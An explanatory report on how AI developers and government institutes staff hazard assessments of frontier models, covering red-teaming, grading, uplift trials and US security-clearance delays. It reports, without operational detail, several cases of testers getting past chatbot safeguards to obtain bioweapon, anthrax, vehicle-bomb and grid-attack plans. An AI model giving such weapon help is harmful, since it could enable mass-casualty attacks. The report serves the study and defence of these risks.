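# The shortage of security-cleared and hazard-domain specialists for AI risk assessment

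## Who are these specialists, and why does AI risk assessment need them?

Hazard assessment means testing and judging whether an AI model could materially help someone cause mass harm, either with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or by breaking into computer systems. AI companies assess their models this way before release, and a few government institutes also assess models. Much of the work is software engineering, but some of it depends on hazard-domain specialists, who have working knowledge of one of these threats. A smaller part depends on specialists who also hold a security clearance, which is government permission to receive classified information up to a stated level.

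In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, was testing a chatbot before its release for the AI company that had hired him. One evening it produced a plan for a massacre, according to *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star. Scientists who had tested such systems gave the Times transcripts in which chatbots described how to buy genetic material, make a weapon from it and release it in public places, and in some cases how to avoid detection. The companies replied that the tools do not give enough information to cause real-world harm, according to the summary in Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

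Two people can read the same transcript and disagree in this way because they are judging whether the steps would work. Anyone with a biology degree can check that the organism exists and the vocabulary is right. It is much harder to tell whether a novice would work out a missing detail in an afternoon or whether it could delay a state weapons programme for years. That takes someone who has done comparable laboratory work or read the closed records of people who did.

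The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, faced the same difficulty with cruder weapons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. Investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced material for an attack in under 12 hours, two for a vehicle bomb and two for an attack on the electrical grid. To establish whether any of it was feasible, the investigators then had to do research, carry out surveillance and interview experts.

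Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. The direct way to measure it is to have people attempt the task with and without the model, but outside scientists can't simply run that experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such a study could inadvertently break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and someone has to judge how far success with the stand-in carries over to the harmful task. Much of the relevant data is also classified, especially data on states' own use of AI.

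AI models become harder to assess as they improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Someone grading such a model needs to know more than most of the field does, preferably including things that nobody has written down. One such specialist is Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. According to *how to solve ai biosecurity* (2026), Casagrande carried a box of a dozen test tubes into the White House in the spring of 2023 to brief officials. A chatbot had supplied the recipe, and the ingredients could have started a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly. An experienced biochemist can estimate how likely a given person is to do that, which a software engineer mostly cannot.

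### Expertise, clearance and permission

A "cleared expert" knows about a hazard, has been judged trustworthy by a government, and has legal permission to receive particular information. A person can meet any one of these conditions without the others, but discussions of AI testing often treat them as a single qualification.

Scientific expertise and security clearance are separate qualifications. A university virologist may have spent twenty years growing dangerous viruses without ever having a reason to seek a clearance. She is an open-literature expert, meaning that she works from published or otherwise unclassified material, and she may well be more skilled in the laboratory than anyone in government. A payroll clerk at a weapons laboratory may hold a top secret clearance and know no chemistry, because the investigation covered the clerk's finances, foreign contacts and honesty, not scientific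 skill.

People most often forget that these specialists need permission to see restricted information. American export rules count permanent residents as "US persons", so a rocket supplier may lawfully let a warehouse manager who is a permanent resident but not a citizen handle restricted technical drawings. Security clearances, however, go only to citizens, with rare exceptions. A gifted engineer at the same company on a work visa may need a government licence to look at the same drawings, because showing them to a foreign national can count as a deemed export.

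A clearance does not give access to all classified information. An officer with a top secret clearance still needs further authorisation to see nuclear weapons design information, which is legally classed as Restricted Data and which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls "born secret".

A retired weapons chemist is probably the most awkward specialist for an AI company to consult. She still has her expertise, but she lost her access to classified information when she left the government job that required it, and her secrecy agreement binds her for life. If the company asks her whether a model's answer is right, she may know but be legally unable to say, because even telling them it is wrong can reveal classified information. The useful category is therefore the cleared specialist, someone with both the expertise and a current clearance. Counting everyone who once had both would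 overstate the supply.

### Classified rooms and controlled papers

The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on whether its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Britain's levels are official, secret and top secret, and "official" covers most routine government business. Some intelligence is also held in compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, so two people with the same clearance may have access to different information.

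Outside the nuclear field, American classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A chatbot's answer does not become classified merely because it is dangerous, but it can match something that is already secret, and a tester who has never seen the secret cannot notice the match. American rules also let officials classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. AI models raise the same concern, because GAO found that the information in its tests was not new but that the platforms could assemble it into viable plans within hours.

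A clearance is necessary for access but not enough. The holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that whoever controls the information has decided that this person requires it for an authorised task. A cleared biologist who joins an AI company therefore cannot read the files of an old weapons programme unless an agency accepts that testing the company's model is government business and that the files are relevant to the test. In practice, this gives agencies considerable influence over which comparisons anyone makes between model output and classified files, however many cleared biologists there are.

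Staff may discuss or store classified material only in approved spaces. For compartmented intelligence, the space is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a soundproofed room with alarms and controlled entry, where visitors leave their phones outside. Its computers run on networks separate from the public internet, whereas the strongest AI models mostly run in commercial data centres. A specialist can carry a printed transcript into the SCIF and compare it with a classified file. But if the test requires typing classified facts into the model, the computers running the model also need approval for that level of classification, which is a much larger undertaking than clearing one person.

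The employer needs approval as well. A facility clearance is a government determination that a company, including its owners, senior managers and security arrangements, may have access to classified information. In the United States, these clearances come under the National Industrial Security Program, which also imposes continuing duties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions one of them, insider-threat training for cleared staff. To apply, a company needs a contract that requires classified access and a sponsor, either a government agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance. Individuals cannot apply on their own, so an independent consultant has to find a cleared employer or an agency willing to submit the application, then wait through a process that can take months.

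By law, only certain people may receive controlled information, whether or not it is classified. Export-restricted technical data is the most common kind, and the security plans of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are another. If the information is unclassified, reading it requires no clearance or SCIF, and a locked cabinet and a list of authorized readers may be enough to protect it. But readers may need the right citizenship or residence status, or a registered role. An AI company with international staff can run into this barrier long before it handles any classified files.

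### Who does the testing

The developers do much of the work themselves and recruit specialists for it. In March 2026 Anthropic was hiring a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives" and OpenAI had a similar post, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026). Anthropic wanted at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, as well as knowledge of dirty bombs, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline. People mostly get this experience in armed forces, government laboratories and the firms that serve them, so developers who fill these posts are probably recruiting from the same pool as the state.

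Companies can also gain access to closed knowledge through partnerships. A US official told the Associated Press, in a story on KIRO 7, that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems. The official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The company's own security researchers, however skilled, could not have arranged that test without the agencies.

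The US government's main point of contact for the AI industry is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order's uneven results. The centre is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although some of its own pages still use the old initials.

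NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the centre's lead role to "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons. The centre also works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and evaluations. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of those agencies, the National Security Agency, has taken a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme.

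CAISI is a small centre that reports to NIST's director. It has six teams, including one for chemistry and biology and one for cyber, and its employees must be US citizens. In December 2025 NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* was still inviting cyber experts, biosecurity experts and structural biologists to express interest, but by the end of September 2026 NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed all six teams as not hiring. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) says the centre receives $10 million a year and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

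Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, by its own account. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel companies to hand over their models and relies on their goodwill.

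The institute's staff include weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of them from the intelligence agencies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), another New York Times story, published in The Star. The reporter watched four of the institute's experts get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, using an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts. This is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful help from a model to find its weaknesses, and a computer scientist leads the red team. Judging whether the instructions would work takes different skills from extracting them, which helps explain why the institute employs such a mix of people.

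These bodies can draw on organisations that already have cleared staff and secure buildings. The Energy Department's national laboratories design and maintain the American nuclear arsenal, so their scientists are the obvious people to consult about nuclear risks. Contractors supply specialists and secure space to agencies that lack them. Private organisations also run federally funded research centres for the government under long-term agreements. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Defense Department designate qualified centres as outside assessors of AI evaluation standards. It lists MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as having relevant experience. The idea is attractive, but staff at these centres already have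 other work.

This work could be limited by the number of experts, the number of clearances, or the hours that cleared experts can spare, and each limit has a different remedy. If too few people know the hazard, only training will help, and it will be slow. If there are enough experts but too few clearances, sponsorship and faster vetting could help fairly soon. If there are enough cleared specialists but they are busy, every hour an AI company gets from one of them is taken from another duty, perhaps a more important one. CAISI's careers page lists no open posts, so the centre is not currently waiting on applicants, and some of the apparent shortage of people may be a shortage of money to employ them.

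## Which parts of a hazard assessment take specialist time?

An assessor first chooses threat scenarios and writes questions and tasks based on them. Testers then red-team the model, and graders mark its output. The most capable models may also undergo a trial to measure uplift. Finally, the developer compares the results with a risk threshold it has set. Developers describe this work in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. The cards explain the tests at length but often omit how many specialists took part and rarely give their hours.

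### Choosing scenarios and writing tests

A threat scenario describes the attacker, the weapon they want and where they would need help. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used three detailed biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company is developing four more for future models that might help experts create new pathogens. It also held a two-day workshop for 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists, synthetic biologists and researchers who combine AI with biology. They helped OpenAI decide which bottlenecks to test, such as designing something new or getting an experiment to work in the lab.

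The specialist contributes here by knowing where such projects fail. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a model that helps only with the easy ones adds little danger. A virologist can name many of the hard steps from her own failed experiments. Closed knowledge probably matters more at this stage than at most others, because records of old state programmes and intelligence about attempted attacks show which obstacles stopped people. A cleared specialist might pass some of this on by ranking the scenarios, though even a ranking could reveal something classified.

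OpenAI's cyber scenarios are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. Security researchers can study past worms and power grid attacks in public reports, so they can probably choose sensible cyber scenarios without access to restricted files.

Specialists must next write questions that a model can't answer by repeating text from the internet. For one test, OpenAI had PhD scientists write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and invent three realistic mistakes for each, which made 156 questions. Another 12 PhD experts took the test to provide a human baseline. OpenAI used 19 PhD scientists in the same way for a test on published procedures. It also uses a 322-question virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological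 risks. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%.

Writing these tests required laboratory experience but no security clearance. Even OpenAI's hardest biology tests rely on unpublished data from academic and commercial laboratories, such as measurements of how three bat coronaviruses enter cells. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because a realistic question about them may be Restricted Data, and companies depend on a government partnership for that testing.

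Tests also need replacing when they stop being useful. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses to judge whether Astra could help novices, because models may be reaching the highest scores the tests can usefully measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, announces a similar retirement. That test asks a model to design DNA fragments that get past DNA suppliers' screening, and Anthropic increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. Someone with laboratory experience then has to write the replacement.

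### Red-teaming and grading

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic recruited experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. They developed catastrophic scenarios with the model, mostly using an earlier version without its usual safeguards, and scored the result. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could supply. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time. A second scale, from 0 to 3, measures whether the plan would work.

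The biologists' median score for uplift was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. With so few experts, this disagreement is hard to interpret. The third chemist may have worked in an area where the model is poor, or may have noticed errors that the others missed. A panel of ten chemists would at least show whether the 0 was unusual.

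Anthropic does not give the size of the biology panel or the hours anyone worked. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. According to the summary in *Section 2*, the April card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a dozen or more experts, with two in chemical defence either among them or in addition. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub summarises the findings of expert red-teaming but gives no headcount, hours or list of specialisms (Anthropic, 2026).

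SecureBio is unusual in publishing how many hours its specialists spent on an assessment. Three of its PhD scientists, with 36 years of combined hands-on laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in total, an average of just over seven hours each, questioning two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to them from 2 to 9 April 2026. The scientists did not focus on concerted attempts to break the safeguards.

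SecureBio also tested Astra, and four private red-teaming firms tried to get past its safeguards. The OpenAI card gives no headcount or hours for any of them. The red-teaming firms' main skill is breaking safeguards, so not all their staff count as hazard-domain specialists.

A specialist red-teamer mainly contributes good questions and the confidence to push back on the model's answers. Mythos 5.1 tended to offer optimistic plans and revise them only when challenged. Anthropic also let its STEM fellows try to design a dangerous agent with the model. Their plans were only marginally feasible, with large gaps in the laboratory procedures, and the fellows found they had to draw on their own subject knowledge to get useful answers. None of this needs non-public knowledge, and a cleared specialist would have to keep classified details out of the conversation anyway.

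Grading needs the same expertise but is slower. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures for yield and dose that were guesses. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. A good expert who knows only the open literature could probably spot most of these errors. Closed knowledge helps when the open literature doesn't cover the question, for example if a model proposes a shortcut that a weapons programme once tried but nobody has described in print.

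Grading also takes longer as models get stronger. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so a grader may need to run an experiment or consult someone more skilled before marking an answer.

### What automated grading saves

SecureBio runs its 322-question virology test at least ten times on each model, which produces at least 3,220 answers. Each question has a fixed answer key, so a program can mark them almost instantly. At an assumed five minutes per answer, a virologist would need about 268 hours to mark the answers from each model. For some open-ended tasks, a second model marks the answers against a written rubric.

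Cyber tests suit automation even better. In several, the tester hides a code where an attacker can read it only after breaking into the target computer. If the model returns the code, it has broken in, but a further check is needed to see whether it used the intended flaw.

Automated grading can only apply a specialist's earlier decision about what counts as success. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring of its DNA test may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus. SecureBio saw an Astra response get full marks for the first time on a harder test of the same kind. Its experts had doubts about the response's efficiency and reliability when they read it, so it remained uncertain whether the response would work in practice.

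OpenAI's staff had a similar problem when they used Astra to look for a zero-day exploit in a web browser, meaning a working attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Astra produced one after 29 hours of machine time. Experts then noticed that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. OpenAI doesn't report how long the experts spent, but their instructions were to supervise for safety and check the results without giving the model ideas.

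Automated marking does not show whether a test was worth setting. If the scenario leaves out the step that stops attackers in practice, a model can score 100% and the result will reveal little about the danger. Someone has to review the scenarios again as models improve.

### Uplift trials and thresholds

The participants in an uplift trial are often novices, so specialist time goes into designing the task, choosing the harmless stand-in and grading the work. Anthropic ran a variant for Mythos 5.1 that used trained biologists as participants too. Five PhD biologists, two of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each spent 16 hours working with an expert in language models on a plan to protect crops from an imaginary engineered strain of the fungus that causes rice blast. Because the task was defensive, the biologists could do it without closed knowledge.

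All five teams had the model, so the exercise compared specialists with generalists and did not directly measure uplift. The exercise took 80 hours of biologists' time. Independent experts graded the plans, but Anthropic doesn't count their hours. An earlier round, for Mythos 5, used six biology PhDs and the same 16-hour limit, according to *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026).

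Developers don't do all this for every model. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier. Anthropic says it used only automated chemical and biological tests for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, and judged Claude Sonnet 5.5 partly by comparing it with Opus 5.5.

The last step is deciding what the results mean. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. To judge CB-2, Anthropic therefore needs some of the few people who know what those specialists can do. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because no expert it consulted had rated a model as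 highly as a world-leading specialist.

OpenAI also surveyed 14 external experts when setting provisional pass marks for three new biology tests, a task it describes as difficult. The scores can be ambiguous too. On a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right ones. The pass mark was 80%, so the marking program's results could support either conclusion. OpenAI took the cautious reading and treated the model as above the pass mark, which seems sensible.

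In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz had already objected to the threshold itself in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic had changed its wording from significantly helping attackers to replacing scarce experts, and Mowshowitz argued that this assumes expertise is the only bottleneck that matters. The best evidence on that question is the history of real weapons programmes, much of which is not public. If the agency holding the files allowed it, a cleared specialist could contribute more to this argument in an afternoon than by marking hundreds of answers.

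The LessWrong review agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. It mainly criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no outside check of the chemical and biological verdict, although Anthropic had arranged one for other risks. Such checks are possible, since the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists red-teaming with CAISI in its contents.

### How many hours does this add up to?

No developer publishes a total, so the estimate below combines figures from different companies with guesses. It covers only the biology assessment for one release of a frontier model.

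| Work | Basis | Specialist hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios | 25 people for 2 days (OpenAI), at 8 hours a day (assumed), shared among 4 releases (assumed) | 100 |
| Writing questions | 156 questions (OpenAI), at 4 hours each (assumed), shared among 4 releases (assumed) | 156 |
| Red-teaming | 10 specialists (assumed), at 16 hours each (assumed) | 160 |
| Grading | 3 specialists (assumed), at 16 hours each (assumed) | 48 |
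| Exercise with biologists | 5 biologists for 16 hours each (Anthropic) | 80 |
| Interpreting results | 14 experts (OpenAI), at 2 hours each (assumed) | 28 |
| Total | | 572 |

The red-teaming figure is more than double SecureBio's seven hours per person because developing a complete attack scenario should take longer than questioning a model, but it is still the figure most likely to be badly wrong.

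Suppose five developers each make four such releases a year. The yearly total is then 11,440 hours, or about seven full-time biologists, assuming each works 1,600 hours a year. Four releases may be too few for Anthropic, which reported expert red-teaming for two different models in September 2026 alone, and too many for some of its competitors. With six releases a year and twice the hours per release, the total is 34,320 hours, or about 21 biologists.

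Few of these specialists work on AI full time, so even the lower total would require about 60 people if each could spare two days a month (assumed). They wouldn't be interchangeable, since a coronavirus specialist may be little help with anthrax. They would also have to be free when developers need them. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 card on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI published the Astra card two days later, so their testing may well have overlapped. If two developers needed the red-teaming, grading and biologists' exercise in the same 40-hour week, they would need more than 14 specialists working on nothing else.

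Choosing scenarios, grading and interpreting results benefit most from closed knowledge, and they account for 176 of the 572 hours. If cleared specialists did all of this work for all 20 releases, it would take 3,520 hours a year, or a little over two full-time people. Chemistry, cyber and nuclear work would add to this, as would the tests that government institutes run for themselves. The headcounts in the cards cited here don't separate cleared specialists from other experts, so they don't show how much of this work cleared people already do.

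## How long does a United States security clearance take?

A contractor's employee waits, on average, about eight months (243 days) for a first Top Secret clearance and about six and a half months (197 days) for a Secret one. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported these figures for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June). The average Top Secret case took 20 days to start, 97 days to investigate and 126 days to adjudicate, which is when an official decides, based on the investigation's findings, whether to grant the clearance. The average Secret case took 21, 59 and 117 days for the same stages.

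Suppose an AI developer wants a university virologist to compare its model's answers with the files of an old weapons programme. The 243 days are only part of her wait. The developer first needs a sponsor, and after the 243 days she may need a further decision before she can see the files.

### Finding a sponsor

A virologist can't apply for her own clearance, and even a developer with a facility clearance and a classified contract can't request clearances for people it might need later. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers, quotes the federal rule that contractors must limit their requests to "the minimum number of employees and consultants necessary for operational efficiency" and must not build up "a cache of cleared employees". A developer with a contract to help defend military networks could probably get clearances for the engineers who work on it, but not for ten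 virologists for a test it might run next year.

A developer with no classified contract has no basis for a clearance application. It could work through a contractor that has a classified contract, or persuade an agency to have its own cleared staff make the comparison. Using the agency's staff is likely to be much quicker, but the agency then decides how much of the result to share.

Government employers also vet only people they need. Intelligence agencies start the process after making a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. The Department of Energy's *HQFMSP Chapter 3 April 2020* (2020), a security manual, requires even federal employees on loan from other departments to do their clearance paperwork through the office that sponsors them.

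### Forms, investigation and adjudication

Once she has a sponsor, the virologist fills in a long questionnaire about her life, including where she has lived and worked and whom she knows abroad. Officials at five agencies told GAO that this typically takes 3 to 10 days, plus 2 to 5 more if the form needs correcting. According to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the official measure of waiting time left out this step, typically up to 15 days in all. Officials planned a fuller measure for fiscal 2026, but it isn't clear whether the 243-day figure uses it.

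The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of the federal government's background investigations, then takes the case. It sends some applications back because fingerprints are missing, the paperwork is incomplete or the application requests the wrong level of investigation. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, puts the rejection rate at 2.9% for April to June 2026 in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Each rejection delays the case by 12.5 days on average.

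Investigators check the applicant's jobs, degrees, addresses and credit history. They also interview her and her friends, neighbours and colleagues. A scientist who trained overseas and publishes with foreign colleagues probably gives them more to check than a soldier who enlisted at eighteen. An adjudicator then weighs the findings against 13 criteria, including foreign influence, debts, drugs and the handling of protected information.

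A favourable decision makes the virologist eligible for Top Secret information. If the files she needs belong to a special access programme or an intelligence compartment, the authority in charge of that material decides separately whether she can see them. Jones notes that nobody publishes how long these separate decisions take.

Vetting continues for as long as a person holds a clearance. Under continuous vetting, automated systems check records about them and send an alert when something needs attention. This replaced the practice of reinvestigating people every few years. DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026.

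Continuous vetting alerts have also become a source of delay. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that the number needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 by the third quarter of fiscal 2025. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting. An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract or special access programme, and ClearanceJobs reports that companies have no reliable estimate of when DCSA will resolve it. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have asked the agency for figures. Until they get them, a developer's partner can't tell when a chemist with a valid clearance but an unresolved alert will be free to start.

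### Why the published figures disagree

Until the spring of 2026, officials usually reported the average for the fastest 90% of cases, a measure that Congress established in 2004. They now report the average for all cases. DCSA's high-risk investigations, the kind a Top Secret clearance requires, averaged 67 days by the old measure in April to June 2026 and 82 days by the new one. If both averages are right, the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days for the investigation alone.

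The table gives the main averages, in days, for the whole process. The government-wide figures use the high-risk tier for Top Secret and the moderate-risk tier for Secret.

| Applicants | Period | Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Oct–Dec 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 | 156 | ClearanceJobs |
| Industry | Apr–Jun 2026 | All | 243 | 197 | ClearanceJobs |
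| Government-wide | Jul–Sep 2025 | Fastest 90% | 220 | 109 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Government-wide | Oct–Dec 2025 | Fastest 90% | 205 | 92 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Government-wide | Jan–Mar 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 | 85 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Government-wide | Apr–Jun 2026 (projected) | Fastest 90% | 146 | 82 | Performance Accountability Council |

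Top Secret clearances may have become faster, even though the two industry rows show a 16-day increase. If the slowest cases lengthen the whole process as much as they lengthen the investigation, 243 days on the new basis is equivalent to about 199 on the old one. The same calculation turns the 197 days for Secret into about 169, which would be slower than before. Both conversions are rough, because the slowest cases may lengthen adjudication more or less than they lengthen investigation.

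The change of method accounts for roughly a third of the gap between industry's 243 days and the government-wide 146, since adjusting the 146 in the same way gives about 179 days. Most of the rest is probably due to adjudication, which took 126 days for industry in the spring of 2026, compared with a government-wide average of 40 days in the summer of 2025 under the old method. An AI company hiring through a contractor should therefore plan around the industry figure.

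The government-wide figures for early 2026 also look less certain than the others. According to Jones, the council first published 148 and 85 days as projections. Its next report repeats both numbers, so either the projections were exactly right or the council had not yet replaced them with measured results. The last quarter with clearly measured results is October to December 2025, when the figure for Top Secret was 205 days.

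The Performance Accountability Council has published two different figures for Top Secret investigation times in January to March 2026. In its report for that quarter, it said investigations were down to 57 days "by the end of the quarter", the fastest in over a decade. Its next report gives 90 days for the same quarter, also for the fastest 90% of investigations. The 57 days may describe only the last weeks of the quarter.

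Older figures are less reliable. GAO checked 42 timeliness statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 36 inaccurate. DCSA had been removing the slowest tenth of cases separately at each stage, as well as the slowest tenth overall, which made every stage look faster than it was. The error affected how 95% of clearances across the government were measured, and much of the data that officials gave Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. DCSA corrected its method from the start of fiscal 2025, which may account for some of the apparent slowdown around then.

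### A smaller backlog and slower decisions

DCSA reduced its backlog of investigations by 56% between January and the end of 2025, to about 117,000 open cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council. However, this figure counts cases awaiting investigation, and a finished investigation still needs an adjudicator. If investigators speed up and adjudicators don't, the backlog moves to adjudication. That is probably part of what happened to industry applicants, since ClearanceJobs reported that their adjudication times were already lengthening in late 2025.

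Demand has risen again since February 2026. The backlog reached 121,000 cases by the end of June, although DCSA had hoped to reduce it to below 100,000 by the end of September. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* puts the backlog at more than 152,000, and neither document explains the difference. The supplement attributes the growth partly to new requests from the military and other agencies. Continuous vetting also contributed, because the number of alerts awaiting investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the quarter.

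Some people in these queues have the skills that AI testing needs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defence agency, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). It was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before.

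In June 2026 DCSA said that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026). An official described the software as making very small decisions and passing the results up to a human. Even if the investigation took no time, the average industry applicant for a Top Secret clearance would still wait 146 days for the other two stages. Adjudication also has some automation for simple cases, but the rules the council describes cover the moderate-risk tier, not Top Secret.

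Further automation depends on the National Background Investigation Services, an IT system that the Defense Department has been building since 2016. Hackers breached the old systems in 2015 and compromised files on more than 22 million people. The department expected to finish the replacement in 2019. By the end of fiscal 2024, it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running, and it projects spending another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031.

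Czyz testified in February 2026 that the new cost estimate was reliable but the schedule was not. The programme had not worked out which tasks would delay the finish if they slipped, or analysed the risks to its timetable. Programme officials replied that such methods don't suit their practice of developing software in short, regularly reviewed cycles. That reply seems less persuasive given how many dates they had already missed. At least 46% of the milestones tied to the system had been pushed back since April 2025, and the government has postponed completion of its wider vetting reform from 2026 to 2028.

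Czyz also reported that agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances in early 2025, against a goal of 114 days. The council has since adopted a target of 75 days, and all the figures in the table are well above it.

### Q clearances, interim clearances and polygraphs

The Energy Department has its own clearances, Q (equivalent to Top Secret) and L (equivalent to Secret). It has relied on the government's central investigators for background checks, so it shares their delays. In early 2018, its Top Secret cases took 385 days, including 344 for the investigation, according to ClearanceJobs (2018).

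The wait has since become much shorter. ClearanceJobs reported that the department's fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took 144 to 174 days in fiscal 2024, depending on the quarter, although DCSA's counting error may have understated these times. The government-wide average at the end of that year was 183 days. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) describes modest gains in adjudication in early fiscal 2025. On these numbers, a nuclear specialist doesn't wait longer than anyone else for the clearance itself.

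An interim clearance, now officially "temporary eligibility", lets a contractor's employee see some classified information before the final decision. Only US citizens with a clean record so far can get one, and it lasts at most a year without special approval. It might let a software security researcher start on a classified test months early. It is much less useful to a nuclear specialist, because an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover Restricted Data. An interim Top Secret clearance covers it only up to the Secret level, and only for someone who already has a final Secret clearance. An agency can also withdraw an interim clearance, and the holder has no right of appeal. Jones points out that if the holder is one of the managers on whom the company's facility clearance depends, a small firm that doesn't remove that manager can lose its facility clearance too.

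Preliminary determinations, which people often confuse with interim clearances, let new staff start work while the investigation continues. They took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts in April to June 2026. The council estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start work before a final decision, but it has data from only about half of agencies. A government testing institute could use a preliminary determination to start a new biologist on unclassified tests within a month, but it would not give her access to classified files.

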